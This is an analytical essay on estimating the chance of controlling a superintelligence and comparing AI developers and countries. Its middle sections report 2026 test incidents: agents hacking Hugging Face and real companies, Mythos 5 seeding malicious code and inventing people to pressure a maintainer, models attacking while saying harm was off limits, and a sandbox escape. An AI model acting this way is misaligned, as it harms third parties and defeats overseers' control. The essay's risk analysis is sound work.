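None of these forecasts is an estimate of p, because they also include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. Let e be a person's forecast of extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control, s the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in the period, and d the chance that losing control of it ends that badly. Then

e = s · (1 − p) · d

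Suppose two people both give 10% as their survey answer, so e is 10%, and assume that losing control would certainly end badly, so d is 1. If one thinks a superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and the other thinks 20%, the first must put p, the chance of keeping control, at 80% and the second must put it at 50%.

Since s and d can't exceed 1, p can't exceed 1 − e. Every forecast of e therefore sets a ceiling for p, even if the forecaster estimates nothing else.

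| Who | Forecast (e) | Highest p it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024, median | 10% | 90% |
| AI researchers, December 2024, mean | 18% | 82% |
| Hubinger, within a decade | over 10% | under 90% |
| Irving, no time limit | about 50% | about 50% |
| Williams, within three years, no regulation or slowdown | 70% | 30% |

The ceilings are too low if a forecast includes misuse, such as a dictator using an AI that obeys him to disempower everyone else.

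In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a state that races to superintelligence as facing a 15% risk of catastrophe. They support this with a 5% median estimate for extinction, the 38% to 51% of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad, and an older survey's 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. None of those figures estimates the risk if a state races to superintelligence, so the 15% is the modellers' own judgement.

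The answers of AI systems don't count as an independent estimate either. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models, whose answers centered on 10%, and warns that these answers probably reflect expert polls in the training data.

### Why short timelines lower the estimate

Suppose developers can keep control only with a method nobody has yet, and researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year. Then p is about 10% if superintelligence arrives in two years, 40% if it arrives in ten, and 64% if it arrives in twenty. The 5% is invented, but a shorter deadline lowers p whatever the yearly chance is.

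AI that speeds up research could lower p if it speeds up safety research less than capability research. If it made both ten times faster, ten years' worth of each would take one year, and p would stay at 40%. But if it made capability research ten times faster and safety research only three times faster, safety researchers would do three years' worth of work while developers did ten years' worth of capability work, and p would drop to 14%. Chen and colleagues think such a gap is plausible. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and experiments on those take much longer.

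The survey forecasts may assume longer timelines than many people now expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who believes that title shouldn't adopt the surveyed researchers' 5% or 10% unchanged, because many of them were assuming decades of further safety research. However, a superintelligence built in 2027 would probably resemble today's models, so what researchers have learned from these models would be more likely to apply to it.

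### Reading too much into present models

The most common mistake in estimating p is to infer it from the behavior of current systems. Optimists conclude that developers know how to control AI because Claude is polite and passes its safety tests, and pessimists conclude the opposite because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 65% of the safety gap that Sonnet 5 closed is a score on a set of tests, for a model that its developer can switch off, so it isn't a 65% chance of control either.

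Present behavior counts as evidence only with a reason to expect it to last, fade or get worse as systems become more capable. An AI that deletes a file because it misread an instruction will probably do so less often as it improves, but one that finds a loophole in its test may find more of them. Chen and colleagues' trials on larger models are the right kind of evidence because they measure whether a remedy still works as models grow, though this is a small step compared with the one to superintelligence. If a speaker cites an example of present behavior but can't say what they expect to change when the system is much smarter than its testers, the example shouldn't move p much.

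Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects to making such estimates at all. She told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but people can test parts of the argument, such as whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures for p, but not a reason to assume that p is high.

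### The range that informed people defend

Yudkowsky and Soares give developers using present methods the lowest odds of keeping control, "almost no chance". Irving's forecast implies a chance of at most about 50%. The forecasts of Hubinger and of the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey are compatible with any chance up to about 90%, and researchers who gave extinction a lower chance could defend a higher figure. Informed people can therefore defend estimates from near zero to 90% or somewhat higher, and this disagreement is too wide to settle by averaging.

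Much of the disagreement may come from people assuming different conditions. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody regulates or slows down, and he might give a much lower figure otherwise. An official who needs a number should therefore write the conditions next to it, for example "20% if someone builds a superintelligence by 2029 without a slowdown, 50% if it takes until 2040".

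## Comparing developers' ability to keep control

To keep control of a superintelligence, a developer needs a method that works and has to apply it properly. Let m be the chance that somebody finds a working method in time, and let cA and cB be the chances that developers A and B would apply it properly. Their chances of keeping control are then

pA = m · cA

pB = m · cB

Tegmark's case for a suicide race is mostly about m, because he thinks nobody will have a method in time. Amodei's objection, that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build the AI, is mostly about c. Suppose cA is 80% and cB is 40%. If m is 80%, pA is 64% and pB is 32%, and it matters a lot which of them builds the superintelligence. If m is 10%, pA is 8% and pB is 4%. The gap between pA and pB can't be larger than m, however careless B is.

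(A developer that kept its method secret would have a higher m than its rivals. But companies publish a good deal of their safety research, so treating m as shared is a reasonable start.)

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and a few days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

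Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, then a fourth that it found in August. In all four, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, put malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

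Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also attributes the cases to the models' recklessness and to their interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It has added tests for both problems, installed monitors that can block actions in real time, and set stricter requirements for outside testers. It also agreed to let METR investigate independently.

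More cases came out on 4 August, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. Irregular, the contractor that had left the connection open in Anthropic's tests, had made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, which hacked a real target. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes this case and another at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had nobody watching the agents live. It is now changing both practices.

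Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have disclosed unwanted behavior by their agents too, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Meta's case, which involved its model Muse Spark, exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

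The open connections were failures of care, so they are evidence about c. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened on properly isolated networks. The models' behavior on the open networks is evidence about m. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect misalignment this severe. Its researchers couldn't trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training, although they found that more alignment training reduced it. A more careful developer would have had fewer open connections, but its model might not have behaved better.

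Counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that never looks for them has none to disclose. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to look for more cases.

### Builder or model?

AISI's July tests let us compare two developers on the same task. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI found, 17 were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* says that Mythos 5 had 43 attempts and Sol had 35, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its attempts (21%) and Sol in one (3%).

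These numbers are less reliable than they appear. Most of the 17 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

AISI's researchers later ran a larger comparison in simulation, where the models couldn't hurt anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved in the exercise. When a model held back, they read its written reasoning to see why.

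| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
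| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |

The average rate is about 14% for Anthropic's five models, which range from 0% to 60%, and 13% for OpenAI's three, which range from 0% to 32%. In this sample, we can predict almost nothing about a model's rate from who built it. The averages depend heavily on which models AISI happened to test, though, and without Mythos 5 Anthropic's would be about 2%.

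An earlier AISI test also found a large gap between two models from the same company. A pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's models had also differed in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse.

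So a voter would have trusted OpenAI more after comparing Mythos 5 with Sol in August, but Anthropic more after comparing Opus 5.5 with Astra in October. This partly supports Amodei, because if one company can produce such different models, how a developer trains a model probably matters a lot. But it also means a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

Even the differences between models are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 scored 0% mostly because it hit practical obstacles, so a more capable but equally aligned version could do worse. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fake, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the drop from 60% to 0% reflects better alignment or better detection of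 tests.

The results also depend on the test. When Anthropic replicated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI had found rates of 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The tests measured somewhat different things, but Mythos 5 did far worse than its successors on both. So we can be fairly sure that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, but much less sure how safe the newer models are.

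### Grades for companies and countries

The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, publishes a safety ranking of AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI from the US, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France each got an F. These grades come from a Korean newspaper report, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026).

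The three Chinese companies were all in the bottom half, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That gives some basis for calling American developers more careful. But American companies' grades ranged from C+ to F, as wide a range as in the whole ranking, so a policy that helps "America" win might help Anthropic or xAI. The grades also partly measure how open a company is, because one of the six categories was information sharing, and Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey.

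Existential safety, another of the categories, is the closest to what we want to know, and all nine companies failed it. The report called their efforts "entirely inadequate", even though it found some constructive attempts. If the graders are right, the ranking shows which companies are better at problems other than the one that determines pA and pB.

In October 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic's technical staff show much more understanding and responsibility than those at other labs, but still underestimate the problem. He thinks OpenAI's culture is worse. That week David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned in protest, and the company had fired three safety researchers. Culture is probably a better guide to a company's next model than any single test of its last one, because it affects whether anybody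 listens when a test finds a problem. But culture is harder for outsiders to judge, and thezvi's comparison rests partly on his own conversations with employees.

There is less evidence about Chinese models. In August the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of an AISI test environment (*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that K3 didn't try to break into outside websites, but Frontier Security's chief executive said that the public version lacked guardrails. This was a private firm's finding about one model, and American models had done worse things that summer.

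A more important difference is how the companies release their models. Moonshot publishes K3's weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it. Control means being able to correct or stop a model, and a developer can't do that to copies on other people's computers, however carefully it trained the model. But Mistral publishes weights too, so publishing them is a company's choice rather than a national trait, and a Chinese developer might well keep a superintelligence to itself.

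Ted Cruz's complaint that the Chinese set no safety limits is overstated. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced its newest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that many Chinese firms agree AI needs regulation, and she called the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Shanghai a "highly reputable body" working on safety.

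### Spending a lead on safety

Even if A and B are equally skilled today, A might have a better chance of keeping control because it is ahead. Suppose A is nine months ahead and its tests suggest that the next model could escape. A can stop for up to nine months to study its current model and repair its safeguards before B catches up. B has no such time if it wants to stay in the race. On this view, the country or company that cares most about safety should try to be ahead.

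Amodei relies on this argument in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In Bauschard's summary, he argues that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could overtake them if they slowed down more. He therefore wants the lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". China's Foreign Ministry has criticized this position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a comfortable American lead would let developers put extra work into alignment during the dangerous period when AI is rapidly improving itself.

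The plan works only if the leader notices when to stop. Anthropic's audits didn't warn it about Mythos 5, and that model was far from a superintelligence. A leader also has to know how big its lead is. Bauschard points out that "leading in AI" could refer to benchmarks, robotics, cyber defense or several other things, and different countries may be ahead in each. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. A leader that thinks it is nine months ahead when it is only two months ahead will either stop for too long or be afraid to stop.

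It also has to be willing to stop, and the record so far isn't encouraging. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all recently weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had promised to halt development. Amodei had recommended a wait before using new models to build their successors, but Anthropic adopted a much shorter one. In an earlier essay, which Lockwood quotes, Amodei warned that competition would leave AI companies less and less room to work on the danger of AI acting on its own, and he saw legislation as the only solution. OpenAI's two-week pause is a counterexample, though it came after the company's agents had attacked another company.

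Part of the problem is that no single company can decide how to use the American lead. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and both are nine months ahead of China, Anthropic can spend only two of those nine months on safety before OpenAI catches up, unless the American companies agree to slow down together or their government makes them.

A deeper objection is that extra time isn't enough when nobody knows the method. This follows from the point in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* that AI engineers can't rely on trial and error. How much a few months help depends on how fast research raises m. If researchers have a 5% chance of finding a method each year, as in the earlier example, three extra months add a chance of only about 1.3%, and two extra years add about 10%. But researchers may learn much more from a model that is close to dangerous than from today's models. If that made their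 work ten times as productive, three months would give them a chance of about 12%.

I would not call that negligible, but it's a long way from a safety margin that somebody could count on.

Even if the pause succeeds, B will still finish a few months later, and it may lose control of its own superintelligence unless A shares the method or stops B. A's lead also can't provide both time for safety and military superiority, although politicians often promise their country both, because B will have caught up once A has waited nine months to make its system safe.

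### If an AI escapes, does it matter whose it was?

How bad it is to lose control of an AI may depend on who built it, though so far loss of control has counted as 0 for every developer. Developers train their models on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so an AI that escapes might still care about people a little. A superintelligence with vast resources could spare people with little loss to its other goals, so even a weak preference for sparing them might save them. If A worked harder than B at teaching its AI good values, A's failure might be less terrible than B's.

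Let UA and UB be the value of the world if A's or B's superintelligence escapes. The builder's identity is then worth an additional

(1 − pA)·UA − (1 − pB)·UB

If both developers have a 5% chance of control, and UA = 0.05 and UB = 0, this comes to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. That is slightly more than the 0.04 that the better owner was worth in the earlier example with the same chance of control. So when control is unlikely, a small difference between the uncontrolled outcomes can matter as much as a big difference between the owners.

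If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a builder's good intentions don't pass to the machine, losing control of a kinder developer's AI would turn out no better than losing control of anyone else's. An AI that took on only some of its developer's values could also do harm. If it wanted people to exist but didn't care whether they were free or happy, it might keep them alive in a state worse than death, which would make UA negative.

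The incidents offer a little evidence on whether values learned in training guide a model when nobody is enforcing them. In one AISI run, Obsolete reports, Mythos 5 first ruled out an attack because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then attacked anyway, while noting that the consequences were genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this systematically by restarting Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model usually said that an attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. Five of the six other models in that experiment showed the same mismatch between what they said and what they did, though less strongly.

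A model can thus learn what its developer values without acting on it. When researchers explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack, it held back in 22 of 25 samples, but nobody could rely on giving such an instruction to an AI that had escaped. Anthropic's other models are somewhat more encouraging. The internal research model stopped on its own when it identified its targets as real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack.

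The same company built all of these models, yet they differed a lot. They were also trying to finish tasks that people had given them, so we can learn little from them about a superintelligence pursuing its own goals. I think the possibility that an uncontrolled AI would hold some of the values its developer intended is a reason not to treat all uncontrolled outcomes as exactly equal, but there is no good evidence yet for preferring one developer's failure to another's.

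### Turning a safety record into pA and pB

People comparing AI developers often mistake a ranking of their present practice for a ranking of their chances of controlling a superintelligence. Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The Future of Life Institute's grades support the claim that some American companies take more care, but not that those companies are preventing the risks. Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5 is evidence that they aren't.

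One can spot the mistake by asking what the better developer would do differently when control of a superintelligence might fail. A C+ grade doesn't answer that question. Isolating the system and checking the network settings would be a fair answer if isolation would contain a superintelligence.

All nine companies failed on existential safety, but their chances of keeping control can still differ, just as two students who fail an exam can have different marks. Critics of the race are therefore wrong to argue that the chances must be equal because every company failed. If developer A has an 8% chance of keeping control and developer B has a 4% chance, someone who can only choose between the two and trusts their owners equally should choose A.

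An official can avoid both mistakes by estimating m and c separately. Suppose she puts m between 20% and 50%, cA between 60% and 90%, and cB between 30% and 80%. Then pA lies between 12% and 45%, and pB between 6% and 40%. These ranges overlap almost completely, but much of their width comes from m, which is the same for both developers. She can decide which developer is more likely to keep control by comparing only cA with cB, but she also needs m to decide how much the difference matters.

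## Comparing the outcomes if a superintelligence obeys its owner

A superintelligence that stays under control does what its owner wants, so VA and VB depend on a judgement about what each owner would do with it.

To find her own VB, a judge can set the value of A's rule at 1 and loss of control at 0. She then compares B's rule for certain with a gamble that gives A's rule with probability q and loss of control otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when q is 20%, her VB is 0.2.

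### Why the owner might matter enormously

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argued that AI won't favor democracy on its own, because it helps autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same deal than continuing to compete. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union broke up and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

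Leopold Aschenbrenner made a starker claim the same year, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". A decisive military advantage is one so great that no rival could resist or retaliate. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he feared that if China developed superintelligence first, it could set up a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

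The argument depends on the dictatorship being "stable". Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the soldiers refused to shoot, the economy fell behind or a foreign army invaded. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), explains how AI could remove some of these threats. Autocrats now need people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse orders that are extreme enough. A government with millions of armed drones could have one follow each citizen. Its AI could read the country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and personal chatbots could shape people's opinions over years.

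A small change in a regime's yearly odds of falling can greatly change how long it is likely to last. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI cut that chance to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. Someone who finds this plausible has good reason to give VB a very low value, since nobody could count on outliving the regime.

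### Two people who fear the same dictator

In a comment on Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars*, a reader called Noosphere89 suggested that the real disagreement was whether losing control is worse or more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. He guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Another reader replied that the chance of tyranny under a controlled AI still has to be multiplied by p.

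Suppose two people both think that a controlled superintelligence would lead to lasting tyranny 60% of the time. One puts p, the chance that the superintelligence obeys its owner, at 90%, so she expects a 54% chance of tyranny and a 10% chance of loss of control. The other puts p at 10%, which gives him 6% for tyranny and 90% for loss of control. She may want to race, while he may want to stop. Evidence about p might settle their argument, but more evidence about the Chinese government wouldn't.

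Multiplying by p also limits what a person can consistently believe. Anyone who puts the chance of lasting tyranny through superintelligence at 50% must put p at 50% or higher. (A government might also entrench itself with weaker AI, which wouldn't require controlling a superintelligence.)

Tegmark replied that even people who think tyranny much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He thought that if both countries held back, they would keep deterring each other as they do today. But someone who thinks a superintelligent tyranny is likely already expects somebody to control the AI. Tegmark's reply works only if he first persuades that person that control is less likely than they think.

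### When tyranny looks worse than extinction

A judge with a negative VB, who would rather lose control than live under B, can find her number with a different gamble. She chooses between loss of control for certain and a lottery that gives her A's rule with chance q and B's rule otherwise. If she is undecided at q, then

VB = −q / (1 − q)

If she is undecided at 50%, VB is −1. If she is undecided at 90%, it is −9.

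A negative VB makes it matter more who builds the superintelligence, but often still less than whether the builder can control it. Suppose A and B both have a 5% chance of keeping control. With VB at −1, having A build the superintelligence instead of B is worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, while making A's control certain would gain 0.95. The choice of builder matters more only if VB is below −18. Someone who rates B's rule that low would prefer certain loss of control to a 94% chance of A's rule and a 6% chance of B's. A person who expects B to torture people forever might have that preference, but one who mainly objects to censorship and surveillance probably wouldn't.

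The sign of VB also determines whether the judge should want B to have better safety research. Suppose A could share a method that raises B's chance of control from 10% to 50%. If VB is 0.2, sharing it raises the value of B's superintelligence from 0.02 to 0.10. If VB is −1, sharing it lowers that value from −0.1 to −0.5, and the judge should want A to keep the method secret.

Governments may reason this way too. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

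*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a numerical example of such a government. It cares above all about its own survival, so it rates being at a rival's mercy as badly as human extinction, which puts VB at 0. The US thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for not building, so the US builds.

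That choice depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose instead that the US assigns Chinese dominance a value of 0.6, and assigns a value of 1 to both its own superintelligence and a world without any. If China, like the US, has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, not building is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.908 to the US, slightly more than the 0.9 from building. The US should then hold back, even though only the value it assigns to Chinese dominance has changed.

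### People who would welcome replacement

Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon, whom Tegmark names as supporters of replacement, would fill in the scale differently. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Tegmark quotes as calling AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable", might too. Someone who prefers free machines to machines with human owners should give both VA and VB negative values. They can agree with Tegmark that everyone will lose control and that it hardly matters who builds the AI, and still want somebody to build it as soon as possible.

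Few people seem to hold this view in full. One reader of Tegmark's essay who had read Verdon's writings reported that Verdon expects people to survive, or machines to carry on human values. The same reader counted Sutton among the rare exceptions. Anyone who wants machines to carry on human values has to care which values they learn, and so may have a reason to care who trains them.

A reader also objected to Tegmark's proposed answer, a global referendum, asking whether people would have voted for the industrial revolution beforehand, and whether stopping it would have been right if they had voted no. Tegmark replied that the industrial revolution didn't replace all biological humans. His reply is convincing for a change that would replace everyone, but the reader's doubt still applies to milder changes that people might reject at first and later be glad of.

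### The critique from inside the racers' assumptions

Katzke, who works at the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, try to refute the case for racing. They grant the racers' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and work out what else would be true if it did.

They argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military strength. If a country's strength grew gradually, its rivals could build their own AI and keep up, or attack the project before it was finished. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate.

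But a sudden leap would also make control hardest, because developers would have very little time to replace control methods that stopped working. A race would shorten that time further and draw money and researchers away from safety. Losing control would also do the most damage in this case, because a machine that could defeat every foreign army could defeat its owner's army too.

So the gap between VA and VB is probably largest when p is smallest. The table uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

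| How AI develops | Chance of control (p) | Gap between owners (VA − VB) | Worth of the better owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradually | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| In a sudden leap | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |

A racer who multiplies the 70% from gradual development by the 0.8 from a sudden leap gets 0.56, which is at least seven times too high for either kind of development. Multiplying averages also overstates the value of having the better owner. If both kinds of development are equally likely, that value is 0.075 on average, but the average p of 40% times the average gap of 0.45 is 0.18.

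Katzke and Futerman are right that a sudden leap makes loss of control more likely, but this doesn't support their conclusion that its probability is "high". They say that they take no position on how likely it is. If a leap lowered p from 98% to 85%, the better owner would still be worth 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so a racer could accept the whole argument and keep racing. Their point about severity is stronger, because it follows almost directly from the assumption that the machine could defeat every army.

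A racer might also argue that the coalition doesn't need a decisive advantage. In 1991, Russia kept its nuclear weapons and the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power. An "eternal 1991" could therefore mean a superiority that leaves rivals able to retaliate, and the coalition might reach it without a sudden leap. But if superintelligence would give the coalition only that much, it would probably give China no more. The US would then be weaker, but it wouldn't be living under a world dictatorship. Racers who expect only this modest superiority for the coalition can't assume total domination by China when they estimate VB.

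### Could a slower path avoid the problem?

Katzke and Futerman give two reasons why a country that pulls ahead through gradual but sustained progress is less likely to gain a decisive advantage. Its rivals would see defeat coming and could spy on the project or attack it early. Gradual advances also tend to spread across borders, so a country can stay competitive without leading.

The military advantage a country gains from a lead in AI depends on how fast AI adds to military strength. If that strength doubles every month, a one-year lead makes a country about 4,000 times as strong as its rival. If it doubles every year, the same lead makes the country only twice as strong, and it would need a five-year lead to be 32 times as strong. Slower growth can still produce a large advantage, but only for a country that stays several years ahead.

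Amodei's policy on chips could provide such a lead. His 2026 essay calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and says China is several years behind the US in making advanced chips in quantity. He argues that if the democracies withheld both from China, they would gain time to build AI more carefully. This is the best answer to the critique, because it would combine a large advantage with a better chance of controlling the AI.

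It would also have to work for years. Rendall and colleagues note that the US has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Spies could steal a finished model, which is much easier to move than a chip factory. Amodei warns that recursive self-improvement could give the leader a "runaway advantage". If that happened quickly, the slow path would lead to the sudden leap it was supposed to avoid.

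The threat of an early attack may be less of an obstacle to racing than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over research that seemed harmless. They think war would become more likely if an AI were visibly improving itself very fast. So a rival is least likely to attack when progress is slow, which helps the racer. But slow progress would not make losing control any less terrible if it happened at the end.

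### Would a decisive advantage arise at all?

To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a country would have to stop that power from retaliating. Amodei suggests that AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker could also send a swarm of drones and bet that the victim wouldn't start a nuclear war over it. He isn't sure any of this would work, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it would fail.

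The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Skeptics also point out that even a brilliant weapon design still has to be procured and produced. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the paper's three authors, argued in earlier work that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Soviet spies, for example, obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

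These are good reasons not to treat a decisive advantage as certain, but they can't rule one out. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Let D be the chance that a controlled superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. If the world would turn out much the same without that advantage, no matter who was first, then the gap between the owners is multiplied by D. With D at 30%, a gap of 0.8 becomes 0.24.

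The same doubts make an escaped AI somewhat less frightening, since it might not be able to defeat armies either. But nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, and an AI with copies in many countries might have nothing comparable that anyone could threaten.

Amodei adds that a balance of power wouldn't protect people from their own governments. Several blocs could each use AI to repress their populations even if none could conquer the others, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This danger is serious, especially for people in China, who could live under permanent surveillance whichever country built the first superintelligence, unless the winner forced or persuaded Beijing to change. It therefore lowers both VA and VB. Amodei does want a dominant coalition to contain autocracies and limit such abuses, so a judge who shares his plan should include the chance that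 it succeeds.

### Power at home

The comparison so far assumes that country A uses its superintelligence as a democracy would. Katzke and Futerman point out that very few people would give it orders, and that these might be one company, a project leader or part of the security services. Those people would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

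Democracies partly rely on soldiers refusing illegal orders. An AI that simply obeys its operators would remove this protection, so Katzke and Futerman argue that it would need moral or constitutional principles that take priority over its operators' instructions. Legislators and the public would have to help decide on those principles, and they can hardly do that if the government is racing in secret.

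Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and warns that they could do so even in established democracies. Forethought recommends that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share access with several parties. It also recommends that governments oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

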